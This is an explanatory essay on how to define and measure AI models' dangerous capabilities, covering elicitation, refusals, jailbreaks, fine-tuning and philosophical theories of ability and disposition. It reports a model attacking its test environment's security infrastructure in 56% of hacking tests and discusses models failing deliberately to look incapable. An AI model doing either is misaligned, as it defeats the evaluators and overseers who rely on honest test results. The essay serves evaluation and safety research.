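# Defining and measuring a model's dangerous capabilities under best-case conditions

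## What it means to say that a model could do something dangerous

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could carry out a seriously harmful act, or help a person do so. Typical examples are breaking into computer networks and making biological weapons. AI companies and government institutes run these tests, usually before a model's release, and the results inform whether and how the company releases it. The results often vary widely with the test conditions, and it isn't obvious which conditions should count.

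An invented example shows the difficulty. A company tests a new model four times on the same 200 tasks, each of which requires the model to break into a small simulated network.

| Conditions (invented example) | Tasks solved, out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model in its release version | 8 | 4% |
| Refusals out of the way | 44 | 22% |
| Tools and ten checked attempts per task | 94 | 47% |
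| After training on near-copies of the tasks | 186 | 93% |

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to help. "Checked" means that a program tests all ten of the model's attempts at a task, and the model gets credit if any of them works. Suppose the company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can break into networks. All four scores are accurate records of a test, but someone now has to decide which of them to treat as the model's capability.

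### The model and what testers do to it

The model in the example is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. What it has learned is stored in its weights, a huge collection of numbers that an automated training process adjusts as the program works through an enormous amount of text. A second round of training teaches it to answer questions, write code and follow instructions. Engineers don't write in the individual skills, so the company has to test the model to find out what it can do.

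That second round also teaches the model to refuse some requests. In the example, refusals account for the 36-task difference between 8 and 44. Testers can avoid refusals by using a version of the model that never had the refusal training, or by training the refusals away. They can also look for a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model doesn't refuse it.

A prompt is the text that a user or tester gives the model. Better prompting may only mean clearer instructions or a few worked examples. A scaffold is the software around a model that lets it use tools, keep notes and work in many steps. For example, a scaffold can let a model send commands to a computer network and read what comes back, when otherwise it could only write about the network. Neither prompting nor scaffolding changes the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further, usually on a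 narrow set of tasks.

Evaluators call all of this work elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation conditions are everything the tester supplies or changes, including the prompts, the tools, the number of attempts, the computation, any training and any human help. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the tested system, which covers its version and whether it is a fine-tuned variant, from its operational context, which covers access, settings, tools and budget. Under this distinction, tools and extra attempts change only the context of the invented model, while training on near-copies changes which model is under test. Removing refusals by fine-tuning also changes which model is under test, though few people would say this gives the model a new skill.

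### Capability, performance and propensity

Each of the four scores measures performance, which is how well a model does in one particular test or use. Capability is what the model would succeed at under stated conditions, whether or not it does so in normal use. A capability that doesn't show in ordinary behaviour is a latent capability. Propensity is how inclined a model is to attempt something, regardless of how well it would do it. For example, a locksmith who would never burgle a house has the capability to do so but lacks the propensity.

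OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes tests on a model that was about to be released. Astra's performance on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known software flaws into working attacks, was 100%. OpenAI was concerned that material from the benchmark had entered the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws, on which Astra also did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results came from an access level meant for defensive security work, not from the default settings. From these scores, and from expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, OpenAI inferred a capability: "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step.

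OpenAI tested propensity separately. When testers used jailbreaks to seek forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave the models very hard hacking tasks in which they could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra tried it in none. Astra was the better hacker, but in these tests it was less inclined to hack where it shouldn't.

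A single score often mixes capability with propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) compared systems with similar capability profiles and found that differences in propensity, such as aversion to risk or a readiness to give opinions beyond their knowledge, changed their task performance in predictable ways. A model can therefore score poorly because it is cautious or because it is weak. A tester also cannot infer a model's propensity from its general quality. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety scores and their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Those ratings measure general quality, so the finding does not show how propensity relates to hacking skill.

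Whether a capability is dangerous depends on the threat actor, meaning the person, group or AI system whose possible use of it the testers are considering. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Musheno cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage work. A model may therefore help greatly with the written plan and leave the lab work about as hard as before. Similarly, success in 94 of 200 simulated break-ins doesn't by itself measure danger,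 because a criminal group with skilled hackers might gain little from a model that would take a novice most of the way through a break-in.

### Why developers and governments test before release

Many safety rules depend on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability, described in advance, at which a developer is supposed to add safeguards or hold back. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it covered. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level cannot be released until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. METR's survey also quotes the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which signatories define tiers of risk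 in terms of model capabilities, and California's Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The thresholds are about what a model could do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the maker of the Claude models describes one of them as the "ability to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons. Another covers widely trusted AI systems that could plausibly carry out disastrous sabotage "if directed toward this goal". For that second case, Anthropic lists evidence that models lack the ability and evidence that they lack the propensity as separate parts of a safety argument. (Anthropic presents the strictest measures as recommendations to the whole industry, and doesn't promise to follow them alone.)

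A model's dangerous capabilities need to be measured separately from how it ordinarily behaves, because capability thresholds are used to decide how strong the safeguards must be, and refusals are themselves a safeguard. A company that measured its model with refusals in place would be using one safeguard as evidence that it needs no others.

The other reason is that later users may get more out of a model than its makers did. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an example. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory flaw) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. Google researchers on Project Naptime then put the same model into a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several. The 5% figure was correct for the original set-up, but if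 it was meant to describe what an attacker with good software could do, it was a case of under-elicitation, which is a test result below what the model would achieve under the conditions the claim is about.

METR's survey mentions other ways this can happen besides better scaffolds. People may discover jailbreaks after release, and thieves who steal the weights can fine-tune them as they like. OpenAI accordingly treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, goes further, stating that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after deployment and that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. Even so, two of the nine companies with thresholds in METR's count, Magic and xAI, had made no commitment to full elicitation. Without that commitment,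 a company could compare its threshold with a result like the 4%.

A developer may act before it has settled whether a model could do something dangerous, as OpenAI did with Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, though it had not yet concluded that it had. OpenAI tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, and two days later it released the model with added safeguards and a *Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was also revising the framework that contains the threshold.

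Governments want to see models early for much the same reasons, but their powers differ. Britain's AI Security Institute has typically tested models, including Astra, before their release, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The article also relays a report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep newer models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Under an executive order of June 2026, the US government asks developers for voluntary access up to 30 days before release. A bill that two members of Congress introduced in November would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Under the bill, the National Security Agency would examine models for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.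 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the government was keeping its testing framework confidential. An outsider who learned that a model had passed could not tell which of the four rows in the table the testers had in mind.

### Two ways to get the answer wrong

If the invented company settles on 4%, it is defining capability as what the model actually does. A model then cannot have a latent capability, one it has but doesn't show, and a developer can make it less capable just by training it to refuse. On this view, the rise in refusals from Sol to Astra would count towards a loss of hacking ability, even though OpenAI placed Astra at a higher level of cyber capability than any model before it. The company would report 4% and perhaps add no safeguards, and the first user with a reliable jailbreak could get the 22% result.

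Answering 93% is a mistake in the opposite direction, because it credits the model with whatever someone can train into it. Every language model that can hack today began as a set of weights that could do nothing. If the tester may train without limit, then almost any large enough model "could" break into networks, even one not yet trained on any code. A threshold that nearly every model crosses doesn't help us decide which ones to guard, and guarding a model can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI warned that the extra checks on Astra would sometimes slow or stop such work, including defensive cybersecurity.

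The scores in between seem more sensible, and one of them may be right for some purpose. But the 22% score comes from a run without tools that any serious intruder would have. The 47% score allows ten attempts, and the example gives no reason for that number. A hundred attempts might well raise the score, and an intruder on a real network might not be able to fail nine times before succeeding. Anyone who reports a single figure as the model's capability has already chosen a set of ideal conditions, meaning the elicitation conditions that a definition counts as the best case. The company has to make that choice itself, because the results of the four test runs don't determine it.

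## Choosing a definition of capability

A definition of capability determines which test results count as evidence that a model can do something. The simplest definitions stay close to those results. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a paper on finding and repairing a model's weak spots, defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across groups of similar test items. Under this definition, one failed item means little, since the wording may have been ambiguous or the grading program may have misread the answer. This is sensible for a developer deciding what to train next, but it works less well for dangerous capabilities because refusing can also be a stable pattern, as in the invented test with the 4% score.

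The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), look for a definition that separates what a model can do from what it does in a given test. They draw on an old debate about what it means for a person to be able to do something, but take no position on whether a model is an agent.

### The parts of a capability claim

Harding and Sharadin consider claims of the form "this model is able to do X", where X is a general ability rather than a single act. A baseball player, for example, may be able to hit home runs without being able to guarantee one on the next pitch. Judging such a claim requires first deciding what the model is, what counts as doing X, and under which conditions to test the model.

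At its core, a language model is a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Harding and Sharadin treat this function, with its weights fixed, as the model. They count everything around it as background conditions, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the procedure that picks a token from the scores, the prompt, the tools and any filters on the output. They regard this division as a convention. If some feature stays the same in every test, a tester can reasonably count it as part of the model, and a very elaborate scaffold may amount to a new model. On their view, fine-tuning always produces a new model.

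A query is one instance of the task, and a success condition is the rule for deciding whether the model has succeeded on it. If the task is adding two-digit numbers, a query might be the pair 23 and 34, and the model succeeds if it outputs 57. The same query can be written as different prompts, such as "What is 23 + 34?" and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", and a model may do better with one than with the other.

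Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase a tester shows him is a query. The background conditions include the lighting, how long he gets with each vase and whether he can pick it up. If the tester used vases from the Yuan dynasty instead, Kevin's score would be evidence about Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are similar.

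A benchmark fixes one set of queries and one way of scoring them. Harding and Sharadin don't build benchmarks into their definition, because a benchmark can measure something other than the ability people care about, and most abilities have no benchmark. Some abilities, such as making new pathogens, may never have a good one, because it could be dangerous to train a model that might have the ability.

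Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a person can do with it. An inexperienced programmer might be able to create malware using a model that couldn't create it by itself. They leave such cases to other work, so their definition covers only part of what a company needs to know about a threat actor.

### Succeeding under some conditions

According to Harding and Sharadin, people who work on machine learning mostly rely on an unstated definition, under which a model is able to do X if and only if it reliably does X across the queries in at least one set of background conditions. A failure under a poor prompt doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, because it may succeed with a better prompt.

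Harding and Sharadin think that any good definition has to meet three requirements. One is reliability. They imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, with equal chances for each. UNIFORM could in principle produce any text at all, including a correct set of instructions for breaking into a network. But suppose its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the correct answer is one exact sequence of ten. The chance of producing it is

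(1/50,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1/(9.8 × 10⁴⁶),

or about 1 in 10⁴⁷. A computer that had made a trillion attempts every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly still be waiting. It would be odd to call UNIFORM able to answer the question, so a definition shouldn't treat a merely possible success as a capability. Harding and Sharadin don't give a figure for how reliable a model has to be, and they think it depends on the capability. With something like hate speech, we might worry if there were any situation at all in which the model produced it.

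A definition should also separate competence from performance, a distinction Harding and Sharadin take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Someone who can spot forgeries keeps that ability when he is distracted or the lights are dim, though he performs worse. Similarly, a model's score can rise when a tester adds worked examples to the prompt, uses a jailbreak, or changes how the program splits text into tokens or picks the next one, but Harding and Sharadin think the model's capability stays the same.

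The remaining requirement is that success by coincidence shouldn't count. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before and remembers the labels, or because he sorts them by how worn they look in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Models do similar things. Harding and Sharadin cite work on BERT, an early language model that did well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using three shortcuts. One was to accept any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer. They also cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. OpenAI had the same worry about Astra and ExploitBench.

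The "some conditions" definition handles reliability and poor performance, but not coincidence. The random numbers used to choose a model's tokens are part of its background conditions. If a tester could choose these numbers freely, some set of numbers would make UNIFORM answer every question on a test correctly, and UNIFORM would then count as having the ability under this definition.

Philosophers had already found a similar weakness in theories of human ability. In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) describe a small child, Susie, who hardly ever hits the dartboard but says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Nothing about Susie or her surroundings rules out a bullseye. So if "can" only means that success is compatible with the facts, her claim is true, but few people would accept it.

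Not everyone thinks a lucky success should be set aside. In later work, Mandelkern points out a conflict between two natural ideas, that people are able to do only what is under their control and that anyone who does a thing has shown they are able to do it. Harding and Sharadin answer that "can" sometimes means only that something can happen, and that this sense doesn't matter for a model's capabilities. In a danger test it sometimes does matter. A model that has memorised a working attack on a common program can give it to a criminal, who can use it whether or not the model could have attacked an unfamiliar program. Harding and Sharadin allow for this by distinguishing a general ability from an ability in a particular setting. Kevin, for example, could hold down a job with an auctioneer who sold only vases he had seen before.

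### If it tried, it would succeed

To rule out coincidence, Harding and Sharadin turn to a family of theories that explain ability by what would happen if someone tried. David Hume suggested something close to this in 1748, when he described liberty as a power to act or not act according to what we will. In 1912 G. E. Moore proposed that saying a person could have acted otherwise can mean that they would have done so if they had chosen to. Later philosophers replaced "choose" with other verbs. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes as standard, someone has the ability to do a thing if and only if they would do it if they tried. This handles Susie's case fairly well, because we can't confidently say that she would hit the bullseye if she tried, and so we can't confidently say that she is able to.

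Harding and Sharadin add this "if" to the definition they found in practice. On their account, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which this holds reliably across the queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that the output is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. When an output is best explained this way, they say for short that the model is "trying" to do X. They mean, for example, that "it was adding the numbers" explains the output better than rival explanations such as "it was repeating a number from the prompt", and not that the model has a will or an intention.

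The definition splits a test score into two parts. Leaving coincidental successes aside,

share of tasks solved = share of tasks tried × share of tried tasks solved.

Suppose that the invented company's release model refused 160 of the 200 tasks, tried the other 40 and solved 8. It solved 20% of the tasks it tried, which is 4% of all the tasks. With refusals removed, it tried all 200 and solved 22%. The overall scores of 4% and 22% are far apart, but the model solved about the same share of the tasks it tried in both cases.

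Different kinds of elicitation affect different parts of this product. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples in the prompt help partly by getting the model to try the intended task. Asking it to reason step by step mainly makes it more likely to succeed once it is trying. They also note that researchers who study jailbreaks already count "reasonable attempts" at a harmful request, without defining an attempt.

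### Testing what an output is directed at

Harding and Sharadin propose a practical test for whether a model is trying to do a task. The tester makes small edits to the prompt, some relevant to the task and some not. The tester counts the output as directed at the task if it changes after the relevant edits but not after the irrelevant ones.

Suppose a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" with 57. If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should stay at 57 when the tester writes "plus" instead of the plus sign. If the prompt begins with an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, the model may also answer 57, but its answer should stay the same when 23 becomes 24. If the instruction is instead to output a random number between 50 and 60, the model may again answer 57, but its answer may change when the tester only rewrites the plus sign.

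| Start of the prompt | 23 becomes 24 | "+" becomes "plus" | Directed at addition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | Answer becomes 58 | Answer stays 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | Answer stays 57 | Answer stays 57 | No |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Answer may change | Answer may change | No |

The tester can check a rival explanation in the same way. If the model is only repeating the number it was told to output, changing that number should change the answer, but replacing "output" with "say" should not. UNIFORM fails the test even if it gives the right answer by luck, because its output stays the same when the question changes if the tester keeps its random numbers fixed, and changes even when the question stays the same if they vary.

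An output can pass this test and still be wrong, which is what allows a tester to record that a model tried and failed. Harding and Sharadin build the test into a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as the task and as success, and write many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Turn each query into a prompt, run the model and record the output.
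4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that aren't.
5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the outputs that remain, conclude that it is able to do the task. If there is no such set, conclude that it isn't.

In the invented example, a tester following this protocol would discard the 160 refusals and judge the release model on the other 40 tasks. That better reflects what the model can do, but the model may have tried only the tasks that looked harmless, and those may be unusually easy or unusually hard. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against drawing conclusions when a model tries only a narrow range of queries, but they don't say how many outputs a tester can discard before the result stops being useful.

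### A model that would succeed but cannot try

In the 1960s Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer objected to "would if it tried" theories of ability. In Lehrer's version, someone offers him a bowl of small red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they remind him of drops of blood. Nothing is wrong with his hand, so he would succeed if he chose to take one, and these theories therefore imply that he is able to. But he can't bring himself to choose it, so he is "utterly unable to touch one".

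Harding and Sharadin see that this applies to a model that developers have trained never to attempt harm. Developers commonly train models with human feedback, which means rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer. Harding and Sharadin argue that today this mostly makes a model less likely to try harmful things and leaves it about as good at them when it does try. But suppose that the training worked perfectly, and no prompt of any kind could get the model to attempt hate speech. It then seems natural to say that the training had removed the ability. Yet it might still be true that if the model tried to produce hate speech, it would. They aren't certain that this "if" statement has a definite truth value for a model, given how little they mean by "trying", but they accept it for the sake of argument. (The case is still hypothetical for hacking, since even Astra didn't refuse every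 jailbreak request in OpenAI's test.)

The same case shows a logical gap in the definition. In ordinary logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If we read the definition that way, a model that never tries would satisfy it, and we could show that any model can do anything by finding a prompt under which it never attempts the task. The definition therefore has to describe what would happen if the model did try, or require a minimum number of real attempts.

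Harding and Sharadin take their repair from Mandelkern and colleagues. On this revised theory, a person is able to do something if some action is practically available to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. Taking a sweet isn't practically available to Lehrer, so he isn't able to take one. The action someone tries can also differ from the one they end up doing. If David tries to breathe normally for the next five minutes, he will start thinking about his breathing and spoil it, but he can do it by working on a paper instead.

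Whether an action counts as available depends partly on what the person knows. Mandelkern and colleagues give the example of Lizzie, who has one chance to press one of a hundred buttons, only one of which wins a prize. She can press any button, including the winning one, but she doesn't know which one wins. Pressing it therefore isn't available to her as a way of winning, so it isn't clearly true that she is able to win.

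The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this theory never explains what makes an action available to one person and not to another. Saying that an action is available to someone sounds a lot like saying that they are able to do it, and ability is what the theory was supposed to explain. Christopher Peacocke had proposed a different repair, which the encyclopedia's *Abilities* (2010) describes. He also requires that the person's trying be a "close" possibility, meaning one that we can't safely rely on not happening. But the aversion to red sweets could be a passing mood. If so, the person might easily have tried, but while the mood lasts they are just as unable to take a sweet as Lehrer was.

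For language models, Harding and Sharadin measure an action's availability by how likely the model is to do it, given a prompt and the other background conditions. This likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of all the outputs that count as doing it. If a model has a 0.1% chance of attempting an attack under an ordinary prompt and a 60% chance under a jailbreak, the attack is far more available under the jailbreak. For the perfectly trained model, the chance is negligible under every prompt, so by this definition it lacks the capability.

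This avoids the circularity, because one can in principle calculate a probability without already knowing what the model is able to do. But many ways of picking tokens leave every possible output with some tiny chance, as with UNIFORM, so the revised definition also needs a cut-off, and Harding and Sharadin don't set one. The revision also brings propensity back into the definition, because whether a model is able to do something now depends partly on how likely it is to attempt it. In practice this is a limited problem, because the definition needs only one set of conditions in which an attempt is likely, so a model that refuses almost everyone still has the capability if a single reliable jailbreak exists.

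The conclusion about the perfectly trained model also holds only while its weights are unchanged. A company could therefore be right that its model lacks a capability and still have good reason to protect the weights from thieves, who could fine-tune the refusals away.

### How hard it is to say what trying is

Testing whether a model is trying is harder when the task is more complicated than addition. In a simulated break-in, a tester might move the security flaw to a different machine, which should change the attack, and then rename the machines, which should not. But a model rarely writes a long attack exactly the same way twice, so the tester would have to decide which differences between two attacks matter. That requires some understanding of what the model was doing.

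Harding and Sharadin acknowledge several limits. With some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the text changes the task, so the tester has no harmless change to make. It can also be unclear how much rewording is enough to show that a model isn't reciting something it has memorised. If two abilities would lead to the same outputs under all conditions, no test of outputs can tell them apart.

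Deliberate failure is a worse problem for anyone testing dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model always gives an answer one too high, such as 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, and rewording the question makes no difference. The output passes the test, so the tester records that the model tried to add and failed. But the model must be working out the right sum, or something very close to it, to be wrong so regularly. A tester who noticed the pattern could say that "adding the numbers and then adding one" is a better explanation, and Harding and Sharadin's full definition allows this. Someone following only the simple test would miss it, and a less regular way of failing would be much harder to spot.

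Harding and Sharadin suggest that testers may sometimes have to change a model's internal representations and see how its output changes. In *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, the philosopher Paolo Santorio proposes a related theory that doesn't define ability in terms of trying. He observes that we say steel is able to withstand a certain pressure, although steel doesn't try to do anything. On his theory, something has an ability only if some state of it is enough to cause success, given suitable background circumstances. An expert's intention to throw a dart is enough to cause a hit as long as there is no gust of wind and nobody pushes her, whereas a beginner would also need luck.

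For a language model, this would mean looking for an internal state that dependably leads to a successful attack. This definition would avoid the awkward word "trying" and still exclude UNIFORM. But Santorio relies on examples to show which states count, and the right state may be very hard to find in a model with billions of weights. For now, the test of outputs is easier to use, as long as testers remember that a model that fails deliberately can look incapable.

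### No limit on the search

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires a model to succeed under only some set of background conditions, which could be any set that could exist, but a tester following their protocol tries only several. One success can establish that the model has the capability, but a model that fails under all the conditions tested might still have it, since the next prompt might have worked. The negative conclusion in the protocol's last step is therefore stronger than the evidence for it.

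One alternative definition replaces "some" with a proportion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Romy Jaster on which someone has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which they intend to act. Success under one freakish set of conditions would then not be enough to show an ability. But this definition suits dangerous capabilities badly, because an attacker can look for the one prompt that works and reuse it.

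Another option is to limit computation. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), a paper on how training improves reasoning, sorts tasks by a model's chance of solving them within a computing budget. A task is within the model's capability if this chance reaches a threshold chosen to separate stable ability from lucky guesses. UNIFORM's chance of 1 in 10⁴⁷ would count as practically impossible in the paper's categories. Limiting computation is useful, but it doesn't limit how much work people put into finding the right prompt or building the right tools.

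Harding and Sharadin argue that a fair comparison of models uses the best conditions for each one, rather than the same prompt for all of them, because a prompt that helps one model may hinder another. Their definition requires that the model be trying, which excludes some forms of cheating, such as a prompt that contains the answer for the model to repeat. But the definition gives no grounds for calling a comparison unfair if a company spends three months looking for the best conditions for its own model and an afternoon on a competitor's. It also doesn't distinguish between conditions that a teenager could find and conditions that only a team of experts could find, given a year.

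## Why "ideal conditions" need limits

Harding and Sharadin's definition lets a tester use any conditions at all, as long as the model is trying to do the task. The 4% score in the invented example came from changing nothing. Both approaches have to explain what "ideal conditions" means in the claim that a model would succeed under ideal conditions. The two extreme explanations fail, and a short argument shows why (the formulation is the author's own):

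1. A model has a capability if and only if it would succeed at the task under ideal conditions.
2. If the ideal conditions are the ones in which people normally use the model, then a model that normally refuses the task fails under ideal conditions.
3. So, on that reading, a refusal proves that the model lacks the capability.
4. If the ideal conditions are whatever conditions lead to success, then every model succeeds under ideal conditions, because success is how we picked them out.
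5. So, on that reading, every model has every capability, and saying that a model has one tells us nothing about it.
6. But a refusal doesn't prove incapacity, and some models do lack some capabilities.
7. Therefore the ideal conditions are neither the normal ones nor whatever leads to success, and someone has to say what they are.

Step 4 assumes that any model would succeed under some conditions. This is hard to deny if the tester may do anything. The tester could paste a finished attack into the prompt and ask the model to repeat it, or keep training the model until it succeeds.

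Someone could reject the first half of step 6 and say that a model that refuses a task can't do it. That definition might suit a shop owner who only wants to know what a chatbot will do for customers. But it makes jailbreaks hard to explain, because a model would gain the ability to break into networks when a user reworded a sentence and lose it at the next ordinary request.

Defining ideal conditions as "reasonable" ones doesn't help much, because two testers could agree on that word and still disagree about whether a week of fine-tuning is reasonable.

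### Conditions that leave room for failure

The philosopher Crispin Wright dealt with a similar problem about colour in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). He asked whether things are red because people judge them to be red, or whether people judge them to be red because they are. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* explains that his method starts from the statement that, under the right conditions, a thing is red if and only if an observer judges it to be red. If "the right conditions" means "whatever it takes for the observer to judge correctly", the statement is trivially true. It would be just as true of shape, or of the number of coins in a jar, so it couldn't show anything special about colour.

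Wright therefore requires a substantial description of the conditions. His conditions for colour include that the surface is in full view, fairly still, not too far away, and lit as it would be outdoors, out of shadow, at noon on a cloudy summer's day. The observer must be attentive and have normal eyesight. Under these conditions, an observer will usually be right about the colour but could still be wrong. *Response-Dependence Theories*, another encyclopedia article, calls this requirement "independent specification", meaning that the conditions can't be defined as whichever ones guarantee a correct judgement.

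A tester can meet this requirement by writing down, before the test, conditions under which the model might fail. For example, the tester could specify "the best prompt that three people find in two weeks", but not "the prompt that works", because the model succeeds with that prompt by definition.

Wright's choice of conditions is less useful for testing models. He prefers statistically normal conditions to ideal ones because he thinks "ideal" would come to mean "whatever it takes". Normal conditions work for colour because people see colours well in ordinary daylight. But the normal conditions for a chatbot include refusals, which developers add to prevent the success that the tester is looking for.

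Another of Wright's problems does carry over. A red chameleon sits on a green carpet in a dark room. An observer needs light to judge its colour, but when the light comes on, the chameleon turns green to match the carpet. If its colour is whatever an observer would judge it to be in good light, it was already green in the dark, which is false. Wright's solution is to put the condition first, so that if the light is good, the chameleon is green if and only if the observer judges it green. This avoids the false result but no longer determines the chameleon's colour in the dark.

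Fine-tuning can act like the light in that room. If a model succeeds after a tester retrains it, the test shows what the retrained model can do, but the original may have been different. Wright's solution would leave the original's capability unsettled. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap accepted a similar gap in his account of solubility. Under his rule, something put in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves, which doesn't determine whether a sugar lump that is never put in water is soluble. A company deciding how to guard a model can't leave the question open, because it needs to know what the model would do under conditions that nobody has tried yet.

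### Finks, masks and mimics

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever hits it. Philosophers call properties of this kind dispositions, and the simplest account of them is that a thing is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if someone struck it. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this account. The counterexamples to it resemble things that happen in capability tests. (Apart from the content filter, the comparisons with AI below are the author's own.)

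In 1994 C. B. Martin described a wire attached to a device he called an electro-fink. The wire is live, but whenever a conductor is about to touch it, the device makes it dead. So the wire is disposed to conduct electricity, although no current would flow if anyone tested it. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) imagines a sorcerer who will cast a spell to toughen a fragile glass the moment anyone strikes it. Lewis calls a disposition finkish if it would vanish as soon as someone tested it. A company could produce the same effect with software that disabled part of a model whenever a request mentioned hacking. A hacking test would then make the model look weak, even though it was strong until the request arrived.

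The electro-fink can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it. Current would flow if someone tested this wire, but until then the wire is dead. Similarly, retraining a model on the answers to a test creates the success that the test then records.

Lewis's solution is to hold fixed the internal property that helps cause the object's response. On his account, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some internal property, such as its molecular structure, that would together with a blow cause it to break, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. For a language model, the natural choice is to hold the weights fixed and ask what the model would do if the tester gave it the task.

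A mask (or antidote) leaves the disposition in place and blocks its effect. Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking without making the glass any less fragile. Alexander Bird gave the example of a poison in 1998, and *Teleological Dispositions* also discusses it. The poison is disposed to kill anyone who swallows it, but someone who then takes the antidote may live. Lewis's solution doesn't help with masks, because the packed glass keeps its molecular structure when someone strikes it and still doesn't break.

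A mimic produces the effect without the disposition. In another of Lewis's examples, the Hater of Styrofoam hears the distinctive sound a styrofoam dish makes when someone strikes it, comes over and tears the dish apart. The dish would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile. An expert who does the hard part of a simulated break-in plays a similar role to the Hater. Lewis replies that a fragile thing has to break through a direct and standard process, without anyone else intervening. A tester can likewise require that the model's own work leads to the success, though it's harder to say what the standard process is for a model that always works with tools.

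Many philosophers try to exclude all of these cases by adding "under standard conditions" or "other things being equal" to the definition. Critics, including Martin and Bird, say this may make the definition empty. If standard conditions are simply those where nothing stops the glass from breaking, the definition means only that the glass would break unless it didn't. D. H. Mellor and others think this risk is harmless, and some philosophers have tried to spell out what the added phrases mean.

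The same thing can happen with the claim that a model "would succeed with proper elicitation". If the only sign of proper elicitation is that the model succeeded, a tester can blame every failure on the elicitation, and no result could count against the claim.

### A filter that blocks every harmful output

Harding and Sharadin apply the idea of a mask to content filters, which are programs outside the model that check what it writes and block harmful text before the user sees it. Real filters make mistakes, but they conclude that if one worked perfectly, the model and the filter together would lack the ability to produce harmful text. The model itself would keep its general ability, which the filter masks, and would lack only the more specific ability to produce such text in that deployment.

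The same distinction applies to people. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, discusses Ben, an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns in a lake. Ben can swim in one sense but not in another. J. L. Austin had explained this by saying that "can" may refer to ability, opportunity or both. In these terms, a perfect filter removes the model's opportunity but not its ability.

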